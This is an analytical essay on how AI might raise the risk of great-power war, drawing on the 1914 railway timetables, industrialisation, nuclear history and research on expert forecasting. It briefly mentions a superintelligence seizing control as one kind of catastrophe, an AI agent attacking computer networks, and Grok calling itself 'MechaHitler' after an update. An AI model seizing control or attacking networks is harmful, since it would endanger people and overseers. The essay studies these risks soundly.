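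Armies can also use small wars to develop AI weapons. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and identifies about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea share lessons from the war, and some of those lessons have reached the Houthis and Hezbollah through Iranian drones. The evidence that small wars speed up and spread military AI is therefore strong. Whether this makes a great-power war more likely is much less clear, because cheap drones have so far favoured the defender by inflicting heavy losses on large armoured attacks.

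Kempkey and colleagues think each of these routes probably increases the risk of great-power war, though they are less sure by how much. They also reject the usual assumption that small wars matter much less than great-power conflict. But they don't estimate the size of either risk, so the gap could still be large.

### How small disruptions could add up

These changes could reinforce one another. A war might push a government to automate its army, which would make it less reliant on its citizens and more reliant on a foreign supplier. Kilian treats such feedback loops as a separate class of structural risk. His other two classes are social structures that make AI more dangerous, such as a race that rushes an untested system into use, and AI systems that change society, such as the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. An earlier classification by the researcher Sam Clarke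 included only these last two classes.

Kilian's addition matters because a loop can turn a small change into a large one, and because breaking any link may stop it. In the example, the government could keep enough trained soldiers to run the army without AI, or build its own data centres. The classes are hard to apply strictly because every cause in a loop is also an effect, which Kilian calls a chicken-and-egg problem. They are more useful for reminding researchers to check whether an effect feeds back into its cause than for counting risks.

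A loop is most dangerous if it pushes a society past the point where it can recover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two ways AI could cause a permanent catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is sudden and huge, such as a superintelligence seizing control. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken the economy, politics and public trust until society collapses after an event that a healthier society would have survived.

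Simple arithmetic shows how a threshold like this can arise. Suppose each institution that fails brings down r others on average. If r is less than 1, a single failure leads to 1/(1−r) failures in total. That is 2 failures when r is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. The same amount of weakening therefore does far more damage when r is already close to 1, and once r reaches 1 there is no limit to how far failures can spread. Institutions can recover, so the speed of failures also matters. A financial system might survive ten bank failures over fifty years but not ten in a month.

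In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news begin to riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Failures have spread through real power grids and automated markets, so there is some evidence for the early steps, but the later ones are speculative. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic did spread disruption everywhere, but most countries recovered from it.

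Nobody knows where the thresholds are, and Kasirzadeh doesn't try to locate them. Her distinction is still useful for policy. Preventing a decisive catastrophe calls for central control of the most advanced AI, while preventing an accumulative one requires regulators in many sectors to share what they see, since each might notice only a minor problem.

### The case for a peaceful transition

Kai He and colleagues think the international order can change without a major war, as it did at the end of the Cold War, when the last large shift in power was relatively peaceful. Like Fearon, they argue that nuclear deterrence makes such a war less likely, and current military technology also tends to favour the defender. Rivals increasingly compete through trade measures and international institutions, and smaller states have more freedom to shape the outcome. They also think AI spreads too quickly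 for one country to keep a decisive weapon to itself in the near term. They consider a major war between the United States and China unlikely, but do not rule out a large war over Taiwan.

Technology that spreads easily is hard for one great power to monopolise, but it also gives armed groups and small states new ways to fight. Drug cartels in Mexico, for example, carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 233 in 2022. Kai He et al. and Kempkey et al. could therefore both be right, because the danger of one great power defeating another outright could fall while the danger of small wars escalating rises. They also interpret limited force differently. China's pressure on Philippine ships could be a sign that it wants to avoid a major war, or it could lead to one.

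In *War and peace in the age of AI*, Sticher offers another reason for optimism, arguing that AI will eventually give decision-makers better information about their adversaries' intentions and actions, even though most attention now goes to disinformation. AI could inform governments while misleading the public, since a government with satellites and an intelligence service is harder to fool than its voters. Tools that record where an image came from could help both governments and voters. Better information would reduce the risk of wars that start from misjudgement, but not the risk of preventive war.

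Some societies will also cope with the change better than others. In RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026), the political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that succeeding with AI is a social challenge as well as a technical one. According to RAND, he wants governments to build their own AI expertise, spread AI skills through society, improve the information people receive, cut bureaucracy and support uses of AI that widen opportunity. An earlier RAND paper, *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm* (Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent, 2024), drew on historical rivalries to argue that countries gain a great advantage when they meet the economic, social and military demands of their era.

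Several of these steps would also protect against disempowerment. Officials who understand AI are better able to correct it or do without it, and people with AI skills may keep more of their bargaining power. Cutting bureaucracy could have the opposite effect if it removed the staff who would have to take over when a system failed.

Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, expect AI to sort countries into winners and losers, though perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim. Mazarr's main concern is how a country can get ahead, rather than how to make the transition safe for everyone. But if a few countries adapted much faster than the rest, their success could cause the kind of rapid power shift that makes war more likely.

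## What do earlier technological revolutions show?

Railways, industrial machinery and nuclear weapons all changed what states could do to one another. Their history partly supports the claim that rapid technological change endangers international order, but less than the comparison with AI might suggest. Railways and machinery had spread for generations before the wars that historians connect with them. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly, but no great powers have fought a nuclear war.

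### Railways and the war of 1914

By 1914, the armies of continental Europe planned to move millions of men to their frontiers by rail, using timetables that staff officers had worked out years in advance. Germany's plan left the least room for delay. Its generals expected to fight France and Russia at the same time and wanted to defeat France while Russia was still assembling its army, so German troops had to enter Belgium and attack the fortress city of Liège within days of mobilising. The German army therefore could not mobilise without going to war, whereas other armies could mobilise and then wait at the border.

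The British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that no government had wanted a general war in 1914. Each relied on its army to deter the others, and when deterrence failed, they were bound by their mobilization timetables. An episode on 1 August 1914 seems to support him, though the obstacle may have been a missing plan rather than the railways. Emperor Wilhelm II, who wrongly believed that Britain would keep France neutral, told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise such a deployment. But a German railway general, Hermann von Staab, later wrote a book to show that the railways could have managed it, and the general staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern war in 1913.

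Marc Trachtenberg, an American historian, disputed arguments like Taylor's in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990). He accepts that German mobilisation meant war, but denies that this took anyone by surprise. Political leaders in Berlin and St Petersburg knew what the plans implied, and the Russians ordered general mobilisation because they had concluded that war was coming anyway. The Tsar's behaviour supports Trachtenberg. On 29 July, Nicholas II cancelled an order for general mobilisation after a telegram from Wilhelm, and reinstated it the next day only when his foreign minister persuaded him that war was unavoidable. Nicholas could stop the army with one order, so he had not lost control of it. The timetables did leave him less time to think, because his generals warned that every day of delay would put Russia further behind.

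Railways may have mattered more by shifting the balance of power. France was lending Russia money for new strategic lines, and by about 1917 Russia would have been able to mobilise fast enough to ruin the German plan. According to Germany's foreign secretary, Moltke urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war while Germany could still win it. This is the motive for preventive war in the bargaining model, though historians disagree about how far it drove German policy. Fritz Fischer, writing from 1961, blamed the war mainly on German ambitions, while Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility across several governments.

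On either reading, railways were an old technology. Prussia had already moved its armies by rail in 1866 and 1870. The danger came from the plans general staffs had built around railways and from the uneven growth of the networks. A technology that spreads slowly can therefore still contribute to a crisis that lasts only days.

### Industrialisation and the great powers

Economic historians dispute why Britain industrialised first. Robert Allen emphasises its high wages and cheap coal, which made labour-saving machines profitable there earlier than elsewhere. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies which countries gain most once a technology exists. He argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy. These gains arrive late because many firms have to adapt, and they go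 to the country that can train large numbers of ordinary engineers, even if another country has better scientists. His argument differs from the common view that a country rises by inventing something first and dominating a fast-growing industry while its lead lasts.

Ding tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions. In Britain between 1780 and 1840, cotton was the most spectacular industry, but he attributes the country's rise to the spread of iron machinery through many trades. Between 1870 and 1914, Germany led in chemicals, yet the United States became the most productive economy by using machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely. Japan did very well in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the late twentieth century, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes to American firms' wider use of computers.

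For each case, Ding checked whether the gains came early or late, whether they came from exclusive control or wide use, and whether growth was confined to a few industries. Including Japan strengthens the test, because a theory of how countries rise should also explain a rise that stalled. He also found statistical evidence that countries with better training in software engineering adopted computers more intensively. But with only three cases, it is hard to separate the effect of diffusion from other American advantages, such as size and natural resources. General-purpose technologies are also much easier to recognise afterwards than at the time.

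Ding explains which countries rise, but not whether their rise leads to war. Germany and the United States both gained on Britain over the same decades. Britain fought Germany in two world wars but accommodated the United States. It accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border after an 1895 dispute that led to talk of war, and in 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of a canal across Central America. Britain could make concessions gradually, as the bargaining model allows when power shifts slowly. But power also shifted slowly in Germany's favour, so pace alone cannot explain the difference.

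### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb changed military power within weeks in the summer of 1945, and some of the scientists who worked on it foresaw much of what followed. In June 1945, before the first test, a group in Chicago wrote the Franck Report. It warned that the United States could not keep the secret, that an arms race would begin as soon as it revealed the weapon, and that other countries might catch up in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had expected this to take up to 20 years.

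Other developments surprised experts. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told the Senate in December 1945 that accurate intercontinental missiles were a very long way off. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957. The Franck scientists did not predict that eight decades later only nine countries would have nuclear weapons, or that nobody would have used one in war since Nagasaki.

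Institutions developed far more slowly than nuclear weapons did. American proposals for international control failed in 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They first agreed to limit their strategic weapons in 1972, after 23 years as nuclear rivals.

Several false alarms during the Cold War might have led to disaster. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a training exercise as a real Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more. It is unclear how close either incident came to causing a war, since other people would also have had to believe the warning and decide to retaliate.

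Scholars draw opposite lessons from this record. John Lewis Gaddis partly credits nuclear weapons for what he called the "long peace". The political scientist John Mueller thinks that memories of the Second World War would have kept the peace without them. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documents accidents and false warnings in the American forces, and shows that some safeguards created new hazards. The absence of nuclear war is evidence against a very high risk, but it doesn't show whether the system was safe or lucky. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the first Soviet test, there would still have been a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one for the 77 years to 2026. At 3 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 10 per cent.

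Nuclear arms control also had an advantage that AI arms control may lack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, note that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would have to look into a country's commercial and military secrets to tell how it is being used.

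### What can a historical analogy establish?

People know these cases because something dramatic happened, or nearly did. Few historians write about why the telegraph or the shipping container did not cause wars, and this distorts any attempt to count. In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison listed 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them, or 75 per cent, ended in war. If the list omitted 24 shifts in power that passed without war, the true figure would be 12 in 40, or 30 per cent. There is no agreed list of such shifts, so nobody knows how far to correct the estimate.

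A single well-documented case can still show that a mechanism is possible. Moltke's answer to the emperor shows that a military plan can leave a head of state with no alternative ready when he wants one. One case cannot establish how often this happens or how likely it is with AI.

Analogies can also support almost any conclusion. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI to nuclear weapons for its risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects, and to personal computing and the internet for its continuity with the recent past. He finds no true break in history, because new institutions eventually absorbed every upheaval. His examples include the printing press and the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases that followed 1492. But societies can suffer terribly before they absorb a change. Printing helped spread the Reformation,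 which led to more than a century of religious wars, and disease and conquest killed most of the indigenous population of the Americas.

A better way to use an analogy is to identify the feature that caused the trouble and check whether AI shares it. Drawing on 1914, researchers could investigate now whether any army's plans for using AI would require it to attack before its government had decided to fight. They could do this whatever role railways played in starting that war.

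### The case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will change the world gradually. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They separate the invention of new AI methods from three later stages: the development of products, their adoption by individual people and firms, and their diffusion through society, which may require new laws and new kinds of organisation. They expect these later stages to take decades, even if methods improve quickly.

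For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that the number of users doesn't show how much they use AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

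They see no obvious reason for countries to race each other into careless adoption, because accidents mostly harm the country that has them. They point out that governments raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no comparable race over nuclear power.

Their later statements are more explicit about what would change their minds. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They also warn that AI's social effects are harder to predict than its technical progress. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as self-improving AI. He argues that the slowest stage, the reorganisation of work, has hardly begun even in software, and he rejects the idea that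 the first country to reach a laboratory milestone will collect the economic rewards. If he is right, a breakthrough would shift economic power too slowly to give a rival much reason for a preventive attack, though the rival's government might not believe that the shift would be slow.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

An AI system might help a company reorganise to use it, whereas an electric generator could not redesign the factory around it. The system might write the software that connects it to the company's records, learn the company's procedures from those records and then train the staff. New firms organised around AI could also replace slower ones, in which case the economy would adapt even if the old firms never did.

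The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the related objection that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, when the most aggressive will set the pace. For example, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. It went offline briefly, and millions of people kept consulting it when it returned. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years, after which today's limits would no longer matter. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, adds that gradual effects in the early years do not show that AI belongs with earlier technologies.

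Narayanan replies that many of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however quickly a computer designs it. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, as the 2025 guide notes, even though the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious. This reply is strong for hospitals and airports but weaker for software companies and AI laboratories, which can change how they work without waiting for a regulator.

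People have often been slow to adopt new AI tools. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day, according to the 2025 guide. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to about 12 per cent in 2024. But a better product can quickly remove a delay. Use of the thinking models rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

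Software shows why more activity need not mean much more output. In his keynote, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI makes that third ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 70 per cent as long as before (2/3 + 1/30), so output rises by about 43 per cent. Even instant coding would raise output by only half. Narayanan thinks the other two thirds, which include working out what customers need and testing and maintaining the product, may be growing as coding gets faster, which would reduce the gain further.

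AI laboratories may be the exception, since many companies say they are racing to build AI that improves itself. Narayanan takes these claims seriously but expects uneven progress. AI does best at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a model faster or more efficient, and much worse at tasks that need creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. An August 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, offers early evidence from two case studies.

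AI researchers also expect a long gap between capability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey with median estimates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A survey one year earlier put full automation in 2164, so the gap is more informative than the dates.

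People could still adopt more capable systems faster. The figures on use date from 2023 to 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then.

### Fast effects without wide adoption

Slow economic change would not guarantee slow military change. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and their own comparison shows why that exclusion matters. The atomic bomb transformed strategy in 1945, before any nuclear power station supplied electricity to a grid. A single government project built the bomb, and factories and households did not have to change how they worked.

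Unreliable AI may also be more useful to an attacker than to a hospital. Narayanan reports that over about two years the reliability of AI agents improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points, while their accuracy rose dramatically. An agent that fails 70 per cent of the time is useless for prescribing drugs. But if it attacks ten computer networks and the attempts are independent, it has a 97 per cent chance of breaking into at least one. A disarming nuclear strike could not tolerate such a failure rate, because almost everything has to work the first time.

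Armies also take time to adopt new technology. Britain first used tanks in 1916, but Germany showed how effective they could be in 1940, when it concentrated them in armoured divisions with radios and air support. France and Britain had plenty of tanks but had organised them less well. Germany's reorganisation had taken years, but France fell in six weeks. A gradual change in military power can therefore look sudden to a government that discovers it only in war.

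Political effects could also come early. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They give little weight to tests in which AI persuaded people to donate a £20 bonus, because people often donate willingly. But a political campaign or a foreign intelligence service can achieve a lot without persuading anyone to act against their own interests.

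Governments also respond to what they expect AI to do. In October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, partly to limit military uses of AI. At the time, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and most American firms were not using AI.

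## Why are these risks hard to foresee, and how well have experts predicted them?

Expectations like those behind the American chip restrictions often turn out wrong, for at least five reasons. Actions combine in ways nobody intended, people hide what they know or want, and people change their behaviour in response to forecasts. Much also depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, and there are few past cases to learn from. Better data would help with some of these problems much more than others.

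### Interaction effects

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *System Effects* (1997) that when actors are connected, the overall result can be unlike any of the actions that produced it. The naval race before 1914 is an example. From 1898, Germany built battleships partly to make Britain more accommodating. Britain instead built more ships and, partly because of the German threat, settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Germany ended up facing three powers on better terms with one another, which nobody in Berlin had wanted. An analyst who studied only the German programme could not have predicted this outcome.

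In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues describe AI and the society around it as a system in which many different actors respond to one another, feedback amplifies some changes and dampens others, and the whole can shift suddenly from one stable pattern to another.

Better data about who reacts to whom would help a forecaster predict the first few reactions, but small errors grow with each round. Weather forecasting has the same problem, and Gardner and Tetlock (2011) point out in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that weather forecasts are good for a few days and nearly worthless after a week or so. Politics adds a further difficulty because people try to predict one another and adjust their behavior.

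### Hidden information

The 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. In a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them. The economist Timur Kuran, who cites this survey in *Now Out of Never* (1991), argues that the revolutions were a surprise because citizens who hated their governments hid their feelings, so nobody knew how many others felt the same.

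Suppose a society has ten people, and each will join a protest once a certain share of the population is already protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests alone, but that is only 10 per cent of the population, so nobody follows. Now suppose a bad day lowers one person's threshold from 20 per cent to 10. That person joins, which brings in the other person at 20, then the one at 30, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

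In a second society, the thresholds are 0, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent. If one person's threshold falls from 20 to 10 per cent, the protest stops at two people. Before the change, each society had one protester, and the two would have looked the same to a foreign embassy.

Anonymous surveys could help, but to tell these two societies apart, they would have to measure what people would do in a situation they had never faced, and be accurate to within 10 percentage points. Other hidden information is much easier to obtain because somebody already has it. For example, Sarma and colleagues note that AI laboratories hold the best evidence, such as internal productivity figures, on how much AI is speeding up AI research. A disclosure rule would give governments that evidence. Hidden information is therefore the problem that better data could do most to solve.

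### Forecasts that change what they predict

Reflexivity is the effect of a forecast on the behaviour it forecasts. Sarma and colleagues use the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry adopted the law as a planning target, and firms invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to do the same. Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Optimistic forecasts about AI may similarly attract money and talent that speed up its development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment.

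Forecasts can influence the events they predict. A shared timetable can help people coordinate safety research, but a forecast that a rival will have AGI in three years could prompt a government to start a crash programme. And if governments listen to a warning and prevent the disaster, the forecaster looks wrong.

Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a public forecast can sometimes allow for its own effect. Suppose announcing a forecast of an arms race alarms people, so that the true chance is 20 per cent plus half the announced chance. A forecast of 40 per cent is then correct, since 20 plus half of 40 is 40. But this can fail if people respond abruptly. Suppose governments do nothing when the announced chance is below 50 per cent, which leaves the true chance at 60 per cent, but act firmly when it is 50 or above, which cuts the true chance to 10. No announced chance can then be right, however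 much data the forecaster has. The forecaster could still make a conditional forecast, such as a 60 per cent chance if governments do nothing.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave a short argument against predicting history. The course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will know in the future, because predicting it would mean already knowing it. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

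In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists discovered fission, which made a chain reaction possible, only in 1938. Collecting more statistics on steel and battleships would not have helped a diplomat in 1930 foresee the bomb's effect on the balance of power in 1950.

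Popper's argument rules out predicting what a discovery will be, but not how quickly a field will advance. AI researchers have found that performance improves fairly regularly as they use more computing power and data, and they can extend that trend without knowing what the next idea will be. But as Sarma and colleagues note, forecasters can't use a trend line to predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A sudden change in method might matter more to a rival government than the average pace of progress, and these data are of little use for predicting one.

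### Too few past cases

According to Gardner and Tetlock, weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals studied because they make explicit predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Nobody gets such feedback on AGI, which has never arrived, or on wars between nuclear-armed great powers.

Even historical cases that seem comparable support only rough estimates. If Allison's list of 16 rivalries were complete and the cases were independent, the true rate of war could still plausibly be anywhere between about 50 and 90 per cent. Researchers cannot produce more such cases, although near misses and smaller crises are partial substitutes.

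Waiting for more cases can make the risks harder to address. LaForge and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which a society takes a technology's risks seriously only once it depends on the technology too much to change course.

### The end of the Cold War

The best-known failure of prediction in the study of international relations came in 1989–91, when the Cold War ended peacefully and the Soviet Union broke up. In *International Relations Theory and the End of the Cold War* (1992), John Lewis Gaddis examined this failure by reviewing the main approaches scholars had developed since the 1940s, including theories about the structure of the international system, statistical studies of behaviour and accounts of long-term historical change. Supporters of these approaches had generally treated prediction as one aim of a good theory. None of the approaches had come close to predicting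 how the Cold War would end, although thousands of specialists had studied it for decades.

Gaddis thought political scientists had copied an old-fashioned picture of natural science at a time when many natural scientists were becoming more interested in complex systems that they could explain but not predict. He wanted theorists to use narrative and analogy more, as historians do. In *The Future of International Relations Theory*, the political scientist Drezner considers whether growing complexity has made standard theories inadequate, but suspects that complexity theory may not be very predictive either.

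Some people expected the Soviet Union to collapse. The dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted it in his 1969 essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, but he expected the collapse to follow a war with China. As Gardner and Tetlock say of pundits in general, so many people make predictions that a few are bound to be right.

Gaddis's case is strong evidence that the field was overconfident, but weaker evidence that its theories were useless. One surprise cannot show that a 5 per cent forecast was wrong, because events with a 5 per cent chance sometimes happen. To measure forecasting skill, researchers need many forecasts stated as probabilities.

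### Tetlock's study of experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about 20 years, ending in 2003. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* counts more than 82,000 predictions. Gardner and Tetlock count 28,000, probably because they treat each question as one forecast rather than one for each of its three possible outcomes.

According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. For each question they divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 per cent, above 3.25 per cent or in between.

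Tetlock scored the answers in two ways. Calibration measures whether things that an expert calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Discrimination measures whether the expert gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. He compared the experts with a "dart-throwing chimp" that gave each of the three possible outcomes a probability of one third. The chimp's calibration is always perfect, because exactly one of the three outcomes happens each time, but it has no discrimination.

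The average expert barely beat random guessing and did slightly worse than simply assuming that recent trends would continue. Formal statistical models did better than any of the people. Experts were more confident in their own fields than outside them, but no more accurate.

Tetlock found that forecasters' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their ideology or qualifications. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, did worse than "foxes", who combined ideas from many places and doubted themselves more. When events surprised them, foxes adjusted their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount probability theory implies, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent.

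Collins points out that the experts did far better than Berkeley undergraduates on the same questions, so the popular conclusion that experts know nothing goes too far. He also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock asked hard questions with three sensible answers, which gave experts no credit for knowing, for example, that an economy will not grow by a million per cent. But Caplan's objection doesn't explain why the experts were less accurate than a simple extrapolation on the same questions.

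### What forecasting tournaments added

In 2011, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies began a tournament in which five teams competed to forecast political and economic events. Philip Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers, tested ways of training and grouping them, and combined their answers. The team won, and the top 2 per cent of its forecasters became known as superforecasters. They stayed accurate for several years, according to research cited in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so their success wasn't just luck. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says the tournament showed that it is possible to spot and cultivate forecasting talent, which his earlier work had not discovered.

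The tournament questions were precise and usually had an answer within about a year. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Gardner, reports that in the earlier study expert accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead. A question such as "Will AI destabilise relations between the great powers?" has no deadline or agreed test, so skill in tournaments may not carry over to questions like it.

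The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested this link more directly. It asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by 2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, but individuals in both groups did no better than a forecast that nothing would change. Combining everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to rely on a panel's combined forecast rather than on one prominent expert.

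Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Researchers therefore can't yet rely on the opinions of the best short-term forecasters about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### Experts underestimated AI progress

Participants in the same tournament clearly underestimated progress in AI. In 2022, they forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI tests. Across all four tests, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

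Experts can also overestimate technological progress. The participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to spread much faster than they did.

A later group of forecasters predicted AI progress more accurately, though over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the actual best was 40.7 per cent. They were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology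 as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

Two social measures in one year are weak evidence, but they fit a wider pattern of disagreement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. It found that disagreement among experts came more from their views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from their views about the pace of AI. To foresee a transition risk, someone has to predict the technology, then its economic effects, and then how governments will react. Forecasts of the technology have the best record, while there is the least evidence on how well people predict government reactions.

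### Current forecasts of AGI

The 2026 RAND review by Sarma and colleagues covers surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trends in performance, and finds that forecast dates for AGI have moved closer under all of these methods. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In July 2026, the median forecast was October 2032.

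The review also finds that researchers lack basic ways to check their forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival until AGI arrives, and few independent teams have tested the most influential models. Forecasters disagree partly because they use different definitions, but even those who share a definition and the same information can still differ widely. An older analysis of 95 predictions found no detectable difference between expert predictions, non-expert predictions and predictions that had already failed.

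The table gives the review's ranking of the evidence. "Robustness" means how consistent and independent each signal is, rather than how accurately it predicts a date.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power for training | High | More computing power doesn't guarantee more capability |
| Investment in AI | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecast dates moving earlier | High | Definitions vary, and the people asked may be a biased group |
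| Performance improving regularly with scale | Medium | The pattern may break if methods change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

The "high" rating for forecast dates looks generous. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Five methods that rely on the same charts of AI progress are closer to one piece of evidence than five. The review also isn't systematic. Language models wrote most of its text under human direction, and people checked the facts and citations.

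Forecasts have also reversed direction. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), prominent individuals moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024 and mostly later in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moved its dates slightly earlier. If the central estimate can move by decades within six years, people's initial ranges were probably too narrow.

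The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates for AGI than Metaculus, partly because it sets a demanding standard. To count as AGI, an AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

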